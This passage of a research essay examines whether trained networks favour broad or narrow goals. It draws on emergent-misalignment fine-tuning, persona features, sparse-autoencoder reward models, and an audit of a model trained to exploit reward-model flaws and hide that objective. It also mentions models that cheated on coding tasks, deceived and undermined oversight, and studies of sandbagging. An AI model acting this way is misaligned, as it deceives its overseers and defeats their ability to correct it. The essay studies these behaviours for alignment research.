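The team then compared the narrow and general solutions in three forms. The smallest was a single vector added to the activations at layer 24 of 48. The other two were *LoRA* adapters at the same layer. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a model's original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns two thin matrices, A and B, whose product changes it:

W = W₀ + AB.

If W₀ is an n-by-n matrix, A has r columns and B has r rows, where the *rank* r is much smaller than n. The team used ranks 1 and 32.

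A solution is more *efficient* if it reaches a lower loss for a given size of change. To measure this, the team scaled each learned change by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each scale. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger change to reach their best loss, and even then the general solutions had a lower loss.

*Stability* is how well a solution withstands noise. The team replaced each learned vector or matrix x with

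x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is random and perpendicular to x. If y is as long as x, this changes the direction of x without changing its length. At every noise level ε, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one, in all three forms. When the team removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, it became generally misaligned.

Soligo and colleagues also compared the general and narrow solutions on ordinary text of the kind that language models learn from before fine-tuning. For a change of a given size, the general solution affected the model's predictions on this text more than the narrow one did. This suggests that general misalignment lies along a direction the model already uses heavily, although the researchers ran no experiments on pretraining itself. They also describe this measure, "concept significance", as ill-defined, and say that their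 metrics lack a strong theoretical basis.

An extra constraint on the narrow model weakens the comparison, because it was trained to minimise the medical loss while also leaving its other answers unchanged. Training on the medical loss alone should do at least as well on that loss, so the narrow solution's higher loss is partly a result of the design. The return to general misalignment is more informative, because it shows that training could keep improving the medical loss by moving away from the narrow solution.

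Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, hoping that some runs would settle on a narrower solution without a penalty. No run was much better aligned than other runs whose training loss was similar or higher. This supports the idea that the general solution is easier to find than a narrow one, although the schedules may all have led to the same solution.

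### A simplicity measure without a dictionary

These experiments give a somewhat more concrete form to the prior that favours features that would drive behaviour after only a small change to the weights. The prior can also apply to a whole disposition, which counts as simple if a small change would install it. As in the pointer argument, a small change should be enough when the network already has the concept. Applying the prior this way doesn't require listing the network's features or choosing a dictionary.

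For a disposition G, the prior becomes

P(G) ∝ exp(−min ‖Δ‖² / 2σ²),

where the minimum covers every weight change Δ that would install G, and σ is again the typical distance that training moves the weights.

Suppose, for illustration, that general misbehaviour takes a change of size 3 and narrow misbehaviour a change of size 4. With σ = 1, the odds are exp((16 − 9)/2), or about 33 to 1, in favour of general misbehaviour. With σ = 10, they are almost even. The conclusion therefore depends on σ, which nobody has measured, just as the pointer argument depends on an unmeasured penalty per bit.

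Dropping the dictionary removes one arbitrary choice from the prior, but the prior still needs a justified way of measuring the size of a change. In a LoRA adapter, doubling A and halving B leaves the model unchanged but alters the sizes of both matrices, so it would be safer to measure their product. A more serious difficulty is that the general solution changed the weights less than the narrow one but changed behaviour more. The team found that it moved the model's predictions about twice as far from the original, even on medical questions. A prior based on changes in output would therefore favour narrow misbehaviour.

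The prior should also account for stability, because many nearby settings of the weights can produce the same disposition, and their probabilities add up. A solution with 10% more room in each of 100 independent directions occupies a region nearly 14,000 times as large (1.1¹⁰⁰). Differences in stability could therefore outweigh differences in distance. The noise test only roughly indicates the size of the region, because it measures the average rise in loss.

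The general solution's lower training loss, by contrast, belongs in the likelihood term of Bayes' rule rather than the prior, because it means that the training answers are more probable under that solution. If the 6,000 medical answers averaged 100 tokens each, a difference in loss of just 0.001 per token would multiply the odds in favour of the general solution by e⁶⁰⁰. To isolate the prior, researchers would have to compare the smallest general and narrow changes that reach the same loss. They would also have to assume that fine-tuning behaves roughly like a random draw weighted by this prior and the likelihood, although it actually follows a particular path through the weights.

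One finding supports the idea that a disposition is easier to learn when the network already has the relevant knowledge. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers trained an aligned model on six kinds of synthetic task, then fine-tuned it to misbehave on each task in a single domain. Misbehaviour spread further to other domains for tasks the aligned model had already learned well. They also divided the spread by the amount of misbehaviour in the training domain, to check whether hard tasks were simply harder to corrupt. Six tasks are a small sample, and accuracy on a task is only an indirect sign of how well a network represents it.

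### The shared misalignment direction

If general misbehaviour is easy to learn because the network already represents it, different harmful datasets should lead to the same representation. Soligo and colleagues tested this by subtracting a misaligned model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Adding this vector to the original chat model's activations made up to half of its answers misaligned. The effect appeared at layers 12 to 31 and was strongest near the middle of the network. Removing a vector taken from a model trained on harmful medical advice also reduced misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model trained on harmful extreme sports advice. The vectors from different misaligned models had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction.

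Wang and colleagues found something similar with a sparse autoencoder whose 2.1 million features were fixed before the fine-tuning they studied. They trained it on activations from text like GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning, and steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most. Ten had especially strong effects. One, which they labelled "toxic persona", was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

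Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied the same approach to four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on thousands of such stories would plausibly lead a network to represent villainy as a single concept.

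Other evidence suggests that the direction is less unified than a single dictionary entry would be. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, point out that activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which can make unrelated vectors look alike. Correcting for this reduced the similarity between the financial and extreme-sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The most similar pair, insecure code and medical advice, had a corrected similarity of 0.27. Removing a medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the code direction had no such effect. Uneven variation could also have inflated the similarity of 0.8 that Soligo and colleagues report, but it can't explain their successful transfer from medicine to sports. The two studies therefore disagree about how much different fine-tunes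 share, perhaps because they used different models and training methods.

The team's smallest adapter, a rank-1 adapter that caused general misalignment, wrote to a direction with a similarity of only 0.04 to the main vector at the same layer. However, the changes the two produced later in the network had a similarity of 0.42. Different directions can apparently produce much the same disposition, and a prior that assigned each direction its own weight would split that disposition's probability between them.

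### A goal, a persona or a style

A model that gives a misaligned answer may be playing a kind of character rather than pursuing a goal. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for roughly this view, on the grounds that the change is coherent and persists across tasks in a way isolated errors would not. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this in the written reasoning of models they had rewarded for bad answers. Some called themselves a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", whereas the original model had often called itself ChatGPT.

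The behaviour also fits a character better than a goal. A capable system that wanted to harm people would undermine its aim by announcing it when asked about its wishes, whereas a stereotypical villain might well do so. Soligo and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as obvious, non-agentic and non-deceptive. Most of the tests consist of single answers to short questions, which give a model little chance to show that it would pursue an outcome by different means in different circumstances. The closest to an exception is an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding tasks. The models did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived and undermined oversight more often.

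A single "persona" may be too simple an explanation for general misbehaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed greatly in which kinds they showed. If every dataset simply strengthened one "villain" feature, their profiles should have been more alike. The test questions alone are unlikely to explain the variety, because the researchers excluded questions from the training domain, and control models trained on good answers showed almost no effect.

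Some of the reported changes depend on style. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a Qwen model on harmful and then safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign it, and later harmful training had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. Differences in length can therefore distort estimates of how easily a model gains or loses a disposition, though they don't explain why training on bad medical advice leads a model to praise crime.

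For a prior over goals, emergent misalignment is an analogy with some experimental support. It shows that a small change can activate a broad disposition that the network already represents. These experiments provide little evidence about whether an equally small change could install goals that require planning over many steps.

### Why a condition might cost more than a concept

The general solution may be easier to learn because it doesn't need a condition. A narrow model has to learn "give harmful answers if the question is medical", while a general one can learn just "give harmful answers". In the simplest feature-based prior, the condition takes another dictionary entry. With Wang and colleagues' 2.1 million entries, that adds 21 bits, which makes the odds about two million to one against the narrow rule. This has little to do with misalignment, since the same would be true of any trait,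 good or bad.

Cross-entropy loss could add to the disadvantage, because it punishes confident mistakes severely. Imagine a narrow model that recognises 98% of medical questions and then gives the expected answer a probability of 0.9. On the remaining 2% it behaves well, and gives the harmful answer a probability of only 0.001. Its average loss is

−0.98 ln 0.9 − 0.02 ln 0.001 ≈ 0.24.

A general model that always gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.85 has a loss of 0.16. It does slightly worse on most questions but never makes the expensive mistake. (Real answers consist of many tokens, but the same reasoning applies to each.)

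The obvious objection is that language models are very good at telling whether a question is medical, so such mistakes should be rare. A model could also treat doubtful cases as medical without becoming misaligned about everything else. A weaker version of the explanation avoids this objection. A conditional rule has more parts to learn, so early in training, while those parts still work poorly, the model learns the unconditional rule faster.

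Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that models do learn to misbehave only in certain contexts when the training data links misbehaviour to those contexts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when a question about being bored was changed to mention a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, less than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned. Adding an instruction to format the answer as a Python string raised the rate to 25%.

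These models misbehaved in narrow circumstances, but their misbehaviour was broad in content. A model trained on data that included poisoned recipes gave other kinds of malicious answers when fish came up. The added complexity of learning a condition can therefore explain why misbehaviour spreads to new situations, but not why a model that learns one harmful habit also develops many others. That is better explained by the model drawing on a concept it already has.

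Some conditions are probably also harder to learn than others. Misalignment stayed confined to code-like prompts when only a tenth of the training data was ordinary conversation, but in the Qwen experiments it spread beyond medicine even when most of the data was good advice. Code differs from conversation much more than medical advice differs from financial advice. The two studies used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive. Teaching models a harmless habit in one domain, such as answering medical questions in rhyme, would be one way to separate the explanations. If the habit spread as readily as misalignment does, the difficulty of learning the condition would be enough to explain the spread.

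### Where training finds the narrow solution by itself

Drake and Eberstadt found a case in which a model did not learn the general solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, once with LoRA and once by adjusting all the weights. After LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning, which was no higher than the rate after training on secure code. With LoRA, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. They argue that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn a separate solution for insecure code, so it uses the existing misalignment direction as a shortcut, while training with more capacity produces the separate solution.

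This fits the idea that general misbehaviour is simple, if simplicity means needing few independent directions of change. It fits less well if simplicity is measured by the size of the change. If general misbehaviour were the smaller change, penalising large changes should push training towards it. Drake and Eberstadt applied such penalties at increasing strengths during full fine-tuning, and the rate of general misalignment never rose above 1.12%. This is weak evidence against measuring simplicity by size, because they ran the experiment only once and the strongest penalty also stopped the model from writing insecure code at all.

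The narrow result also depends on the data and the model. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still made about 22% of answers misaligned. When models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were trained on insecure code with LoRA, at most about 2% of their answers were misaligned at every rank. A usable prior would therefore need a separate penalty for each combination of dataset, model and training method, but the efficiency measurements come from one layer of one model.

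A prior built from a network's features would have to predict the effects of fine-tuning in advance, which Soligo and colleagues say they have not tested. Zhang and colleagues come closest. They used a model's activations on test questions before any harmful fine-tuning to predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer each one. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, so the original network contains some information about where misbehaviour will appear. But its features did not determine the outcome alone, because the same network showed different patterns of misbehaviour after training on different datasets.

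## Reward models and a hidden objective described with sparse-autoencoder features

The fine-tuning experiments compared a narrow disposition with a general one but didn't describe either in terms of the network's features. Work on *reward models* comes closer to doing so. A reward model is a network that has learned to score answers as human raters would, and developers use its scores to train other models. It gives each answer a single number, so researchers can reconstruct that number as a weighted sum of SAE features and see which features raise or lower it.

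### A goal as a sparse weighted sum

Write z₁(x) to z_K(x) for the activations of the K dictionary features on a text x. A goal hypothesis is then a list of weights w₁ to w_K, and it gives the text the value

R(x) = Σ wᵢ zᵢ(x).

A feature with a positive weight makes a text more valuable, one with a negative weight makes it less valuable, and one with a weight of zero doesn't matter. Most reward models learn from pairs of answers, on the assumption that a rater chooses answer y over answer y′ with probability σ(R(y) − R(y′)). The likelihood P(B|w) is the product of these probabilities over all the observed choices B.

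A *Laplace prior* gives each weight the density

p(wᵢ) = (1/2b) exp(−|wᵢ| / b),

which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off at a rate set by b. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior and taking logarithms gives

−log P(w|B) = −log P(B|w) + (1/b) Σ |wᵢ| + constant.

The first term on the right is the ordinary training loss, summed over the choices. The second is an *L1 penalty*, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and has strength λ = 1/b. Fitting the weights with an L1 penalty therefore means looking for the most probable goal under a Laplace prior, even if the penalty was chosen only to make the result easy to read. Ramachandran and Amir found an implicit prior in Ng and Russell's algorithm in much the same way.

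The penalty favours goals with few features because it sets small weights to exactly zero. Suppose the data alone would give a weight the value a, and the loss at any value w is (w − a)²/2. Adding the penalty λ|w| moves the best value towards zero by λ, or to exactly zero if a is smaller than λ in size. With λ = 0.5, weights of 3 and 0.4 become 2.5 and 0. A Gaussian prior, which leads to a penalty of λw²/2, shrinks every weight without removing any, so the same two weights become 2 and 0.27.

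The Laplace prior penalises extra features much less than the description-length prior does, because its penalty depends on total weight and not on the number of features. Suppose the "coin" direction in a CoinRun dictionary lies halfway between perpendicular directions for "round" and "yellow". A coin that activates the coin entry by 1 would activate each of the other two by 0.71. A goal can therefore give the coin a value of 1 with either a weight of 1 on the coin entry or weights of 0.71 on both of the others, 1.41 in total. With b = 1, the Laplace prior makes the single-entry goal about 1.5 times as probable as the two-entry goal. Under the description-length prior, using one entry instead of two made a goal 8,192 times as probable, a difference of 13 bits.

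A Laplace prior also doesn't encode the belief that most weights are zero. It gives each weight zero probability of being exactly zero, and zeros appear only because the fit selects the single most probable goal. A *spike-and-slab* prior encodes this belief directly by giving each weight a probability 1 − q of being zero. Each feature that a goal uses then adds log₂((1 − q)/q) bits to the penalty, on top of the bits for its weight. If a researcher expects about one feature in K to matter, so that q = 1/K, this is almost exactly log₂ K bits, the number needed to name a feature in the description-length prior.

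Someone still has to choose b or q, and in practice people adjust the penalty until the model predicts well or the list of features is short enough to read. Meeting either criterion is not evidence about how narrow the goals of trained networks tend to be.

### A reward model with one weight per feature

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model of this form, called SARM. They trained SAEs on activations from halfway through two Llama 3 language models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used only the last token of each sentence, to get features that reflect the meaning of the whole sentence. Then they discarded the upper half of each network and attached one weight to each dictionary feature, so that the reward is the sum written above. They set the weights by training on about 80,000 pairs of answers.

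The larger model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and its dictionary has 65,536 features, 16 times as many. The SAE keeps at most the 192 strongest activations for any answer. GPT-4o described the features from texts that activated them. Features for calculations and programming (+0.00080) and ethical considerations (+0.00071) had positive weights, while features for derogatory and offensive language (−0.00083) and harmful advice (−0.00088) had negative weights.

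SARM makes the explanation of each score short, but the goal itself may still be long. Different answers activate different features, and the standard reward-model objective used in training has no penalty on the weights. If a tenth of the features had weights that mattered, and each feature took 16 bits to name and 4 bits for its weight, the goal would take about 131,000 bits to state. The example weights are also similar in size, but this may be because they didn't have time to spread out. Training took fewer than 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.000004, and common optimisers move a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step.

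Expressing preferences in terms of these features doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model gives the best of several answers the highest score, the larger SARM model scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained SAE encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score dropped to 68.4. Learned features therefore appear to represent human preferences better than arbitrary directions do.

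The researchers also multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. The scores of good answers to safety questions rose, and other scores hardly changed. The rise was almost guaranteed, because the reward is a sum and they had picked a feature that tends to be active on good safety answers. The lack of change elsewhere is more informative, since it means the feature was seldom active on anything else.

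The main difficulty for a feature-based prior is that SARM's vocabulary of features changed during training. Zhang and colleagues froze the SAE encoder but kept training the layers below it, so a feature that responded to one property in the original language model may respond to another in the finished reward model. The vocabulary has therefore partly adapted to the preferences it is used to describe. *SteerRM* (2026), a method for removing biases from reward models, instead uses a public dictionary of 131,072 features trained on the original language model. This keeps the vocabulary fixed, but the dictionary may fit the reward model less well.

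### Features that separate chosen answers from rejected ones

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, left the reward model as it was and looked for the features most closely connected with safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs of answers, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from three quarters of the way through the network. For each feature i, they added up its activations over all the chosen answers (hᵢ⁺) and over all the rejected ones (hᵢ⁻), and calculated

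sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C),

where C is the average total activation of a feature. This constant stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the highest-scoring features for their relevance to safety, and 32 of them received the top rating.

To test these features, Shi and colleagues used them to find the pairs of answers that teach safety most clearly. They reversed the labels of those pairs, so that the worse answer counted as the better one, and trained new reward models on the altered data. These are the results for the smaller model when they reversed 5% of the pairs:

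| Pairs reversed | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 89.39 |
| Chosen at random | 92.84 | 84.08 |
| Chosen by the reward model's own scores | 77.70 | 57.54 |
| Chosen by the 32 safety features | 71.76 | 91.34 |

The features made it possible to damage one aspect of the model's preferences without damaging the rest. They could also improve that aspect. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised the safety result to 94.20.

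This is good evidence that the features track something real in the preference data, but weaker evidence that the reward model uses them to score answers. The score sᵢ measures whether a feature is more active on chosen answers, not how much it contributes to the reward. Steering the original reward model with these features would test whether they affect the reward.

The top feature also shows the risk of trusting a label. GPT-4o labelled it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its score is +0.59, so it must be nearly four times as active on the chosen answers as on the rejected ones. It probably responds to answers that mention a harm in order to object to it. Someone who read only the label would guess that the reward model penalises this feature, and would get the sign of the goal wrong.

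### From the reward model to the model it trains

Even a complete description of a reward model would not be enough to identify the goal of the agent trained on it. CoinRun's reward was simple and fully known, and the agent still learned to run to the end of the level. But the description would list properties that training encouraged, and a prior could give those properties more weight.

Marks and colleagues examined the trained models themselves. In their main test, they rewarded small language models for using positive words, based on a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. They trained SAEs on the five layers that had changed most, then trained probes on the SAE outputs to estimate how much reward the model associated with each word. The estimates barely matched the list's ranking. The rank correlation (1 is a perfect match) was between 0.02 and 0.09 for the three models,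 and only the highest value was statistically significant. In one model, the probe scored "precious" at −0.81, although its score on the list was 2.7.

The probes got the sign right for 76% to 92% of words. On the easier task of telling rewarded text from unrewarded text, their accuracy was at least 99.8%. This result is less impressive than it seems, because language models can distinguish polite text from toxic text well before feedback training. A probe on the original model might therefore do nearly as well. Marks and colleagues compared their word-level probe with an untrained probe, a much easier baseline to beat.

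They also removed features that GPT-4 had labeled as relevant to the task. The average reward of the models' outputs fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and didn't change in the third. Whatever made these models favor positive words was mostly outside the features GPT-4 had labeled as relevant.

None of these projects defines a prior over goals, or tests one on cases where rival goals lead to different behaviour.

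### A model trained to please reward models

A test of that kind needs a model with a known goal. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how researchers made one from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when it makes no sense in the dish. They trained Claude on documents that presented these flaws as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

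The model went on to exploit the other five, along with new flaws that it learned about only during testing. The behaviours have nothing in common except that the model believed reward models would rate them highly, so Anthropic concluded that it had acquired the general objective of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers then trained it never to admit this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions.

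"Follow these 47 habits" and "do what reward models rate highly" both fit the training. The five held-out flaws can help distinguish between them, as the moved coin does in CoinRun. Suppose a model with only the habits would exploit a held-out flaw with probability 0.05, and a model with the general objective would do so with probability 0.8. Each exploited flaw then multiplies the odds in favour of the general objective by 16. If the flaws are independent evidence, all five together multiply the odds by about a million.

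A feature-based prior could have favoured the general objective before this test, because it takes fewer bits to describe. If naming a feature takes 17 bits and giving its weight takes 4, 47 separate habits would take 987 bits, while a single feature for "what reward models rate highly" would take 21. But this depends on the dictionary containing that feature, and a dictionary learned before the model was trained on the documents might not.

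### What the auditing teams found

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. They had different levels of access to the model and its training data, and one team had no access to the data. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours. It then had to explain the behaviour and list others with the same cause.

Of the four teams, only the three with access to the training data succeeded. Each found the small part of the data that described the flaws, and could then read the list or ask the model for everything it knew about reward models. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and points out that a real model may have no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with it.

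The teams also learned a lot from the model's behaviour. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the beginning of its private reasoning, it sometimes continued with reminders not to mention reward models. In later tests, the researchers had the model write the user's messages as well as its own. The user messages it wrote were less secretive and included questions that pointed to the hidden objective.

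SAE features produced the fastest success. One researcher found the crucial documents in 90 minutes by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through the features that became active. One of these features was also strongly active on the training documents about reward models' flaws. But the researchers found the same documents just as easily by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence, so in this case the SAE did little more than an ordinary search engine could.

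A second experiment is more favourable to SAEs, because their features explained a behaviour that searching the data could not. If an auditor asks why the model put chocolate in an omelette, searching the data for similar text only turns up more recipes. The features active while the model writes the recipe include some about cooking and some about reward models' flaws. Turning the features about reward models' flaws on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

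This is the strongest evidence so far that a dictionary can help explain why a model does something, but it doesn't locate the goal in the dictionary. A feature for "reward models like chocolate" represents a belief about reward models. Switching it off would stop the model from adding chocolate even if the model still had the goal of getting high scores, because it would lose the information about how to get them. Switching off the goal would have the same effect. To separate the two, researchers could look for a feature whose removal stops the model from exploiting any of the 52 flaws but leaves it able to describe them all.

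Anthropic does not claim that the audit established the practical value of interpretability.

### Later audits

Researchers have since rebuilt the model with the 52 flaws on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and tried other tools on it. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on that trains a model to report its own learned behaviours. In answer to 100 general questions, the rebuilt model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, including one it had generalised to without direct training, but it never reported trying to get high scores from reward models.

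*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gives each possible next token before and after fine-tuning. The tokens that stood out were related to at least a third of the 52 flaws. They included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another flaw. This method needs no dictionary of features, but it only lists topics the model has started to write about, so the auditor has to guess the objective that connects them.

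Both results concern the symptoms more than the cause, and a prior is useful for inferring the cause from the symptoms. Given "chocolate", "Kotlin" and fifteen other tokens, an auditor has to decide whether the model has seventeen habits or one objective. A prior that penalizes each additional term will strongly favour one objective, provided its vocabulary can express that objective.

There is less evidence on SAEs from other audits. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) includes them among its tests, on the reasoning that a model must represent a secret internally to use it. This is close to the argument that a network can't pursue what it doesn't represent. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that hide their abilities, the auditors skipped SAEs because training them would have taken too long. The researchers tried SAEs after the answers were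 known, but remained "largely divided" on how useful they would have been.

All these audits use behaviours that researchers implanted through narrow training, which may leave unusually clear traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary a lot with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether tools that work on implanted behaviours also work on behaviours that arise naturally. The specific concern for a prior is that a model recently trained on many documents about reward models may have a dedicated feature for them, while a goal that develops gradually over long training might be spread over many features.

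### Inferring a reward from a language model's outputs

One can also infer a reward from a model's behaviour and choose the terms to describe it in, without first examining the model's features. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used their own reward model to train language models with 70 and 410 million parameters to be less toxic, then applied inverse reinforcement learning to the trained models. They treated these models' non-toxic outputs as examples of good behaviour and the original models' toxic outputs as examples of bad behaviour, and looked for a reward that scored the good outputs higher.

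The reward they fitted is a weighted sum, R(o) = w·h(o) + c, where h(o) is the original model's internal representation of an output o. It classified text as toxic or non-toxic with about 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. This is a modest test of goal inference because the researchers already knew the goal was to avoid toxicity and used it to sort the examples. A hidden second goal, such as writing shorter answers, would have affected the fit only if it also separated the same two groups.

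The vocabulary that Joselowitz and colleagues use lies between a human one and an SAE dictionary. The numbers in h(o) come from a network, but a single number usually has no clear meaning. The algorithm limits the sum of the squared weights, which, like a Gaussian prior, does not favor goals with few terms. The paper leaves the choice of representation open, so one could replace h(o) with SAE features and the limit with an L1 penalty. This would combine a feature-based prior with a likelihood using only existing methods, but it would still need pairs of outputs on which rival goals disagree.

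### Objectives in words

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method that approximates a reward by a weighted combination of at most k objectives, each a short English phrase. This is a sparse sum like the one at the start of this section, but Obj-Disco limits the number of terms instead of penalizing their weights.

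Obj-Disco builds a list of objectives one at a time. It finds prompts on which the current list predicts the reward badly and shows a language model how the trained model's answers to them changed during training. The language model proposes objectives that could explain the change. Obj-Disco keeps the one that reduces the prediction error most, if other language models can score answers consistently from its description and if those scores follow a smooth trend during training.

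One test used a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. Obj-Disco described it as rewarding specific and clear practical advice (with a weight of 0.35), longer answers (0.27) and greater willingness to discuss illegal or unethical acts (0.08). Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 trials. A simpler method, which showed a language model a random sample of answers, never found one. Using a list of 15 objectives that people had written in advance found one in 44.1% of trials, so someone who already knew what to look for could get much of the benefit of an open search.

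Chen and colleagues also trained new models on the discovered objectives. On the original reward, these models consistently scored more than 90% as high as models trained on that reward itself. This measure doesn't subtract what the model would have scored without any training, so 90% may represent much less than 90% of the improvement. It also can't distinguish between objectives that lead to the same high scores. When people compared the answers, they judged the Obj-Disco model's answer most similar to the original in 35.6% of cases, compared with 20.6% for a model with no such training.

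English phrases are also less clear than they seem. In another study, people who saw examples of an objective picked its description correctly from four options 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

### Objectives in code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for writing rewards as Python programs. A language model looks at examples of expert behaviour and writes several programs that assign a reward to each state. The method scores each program by how well it separates expert states from others, and the language model revises the better programs using states they got wrong. The method then trains an agent on the best program and adds the agent's behaviour to the non-expert examples. If the agent has found a way to earn the reward that the expert never used, the next round of programs can stop rewarding it.

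Sapora and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. An agent trained on an inferred program averaged 6,085 points with a four-legged robot, compared with 6,239 for an agent trained on the true reward. The gap was larger with a two-legged walker, at 2,229 against 2,675. The programs are therefore useful for training, but they may not match the expert's goal, since many rewards lead to the same behaviour.

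GRACE and Obj-Disco both depend on a prior that neither states. A language model writes the candidate goals, so a goal it is unlikely to generate has little chance of being considered. Its candidates reflect the text it learned from, which makes this a human-concept prior. Giving unlikely goals a little more weight can't correct the prior, because no list of all the goals exists.

### What each vocabulary can express

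| Terms of the goal | Used by | Expresses easily | Has trouble with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | Zhang and colleagues | Properties the network encodes, including ones without a name | Conditions, counts and order; properties missing from the dictionary |
| Raw activations | Joselowitz and colleagues | Any weighted sum of the network's internal values | Descriptions that people can read |
| English phrases | Chen and colleagues | Broad aims and conditions | Properties without a name |
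| Program code | Sapora and colleagues | Conditions, counts, thresholds and order | Anything that is hard to calculate from the inputs |

The chocolate habit, for example, has a short description in English, "put chocolate in recipes", and a program could check whether a text is a recipe and then look for the word "chocolate". A weighted sum of a "recipe" feature and a "chocolate" feature describes the habit poorly, because it also rewards recipes without chocolate and chocolate outside recipes. If the dictionary had a feature for chocolate in recipes, a single weight would be enough.

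The objective behind the habit, "get a high score from reward models", is again easy to state in English. Code can express it only by calling a reward model or listing all 52 flaws, and the list would miss any flaw the network learned about later. A sparse-autoencoder dictionary can express it in one term if the network has a feature for what it expects reward models to like. That feature would track the network's beliefs, so the same goal would predict new behaviour as soon as the network learned of a new flaw.

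Obj-Disco would have a different difficulty with this model. It looks for trends in the answers, and an objective such as "add chocolate to recipes" would pass its checks because judges can recognise chocolate. "Please the reward model" might fail them, because a judge who didn't know about the invented flaws couldn't tell which answers the reward model would score highly. In that case, the method would return a list of accurate habits but omit the objective that explains them. Objectives without an English name would fail the same check, even if the network had a feature for them and all its behaviour depended on that feature.

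## How the choice of feature dictionary changes the prior

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to choose its size, type and random seed. These choices are unrelated to the goals of the network under study, but they affect which features end up in the dictionary, and therefore any prior that counts dictionary entries. In the first CoinRun example, a missing coin entry made the odds 8,192 to 1 against the coin. With dictionaries of realistic size, the odds can move much further in either direction.

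### Two dictionaries for one agent

Suppose two researchers study the same CoinRun agent and have only seen it play levels with the coin in its usual place. Each trains an SAE on the agent's activations. Dictionary A has 16,384 (2¹⁴) entries, so naming one takes 14 bits. One entry represents coins, but representing the right-hand wall takes two, perhaps "vertical edge" and "right side of the screen". Dictionary B has 131,072 (2¹⁷) entries, so naming one takes 17 bits. It has a single entry for the wall but three for coins: on the ground, on a ledge and partly out of view.

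| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 1 entry: 14 bits | 3 entries: 51 bits |
| Reach the right-hand wall | 2 entries: 28 bits | 1 entry: 17 bits |
| Prior odds | 2¹⁴ to 1 for the coin | 2³⁴ to 1 for the wall |

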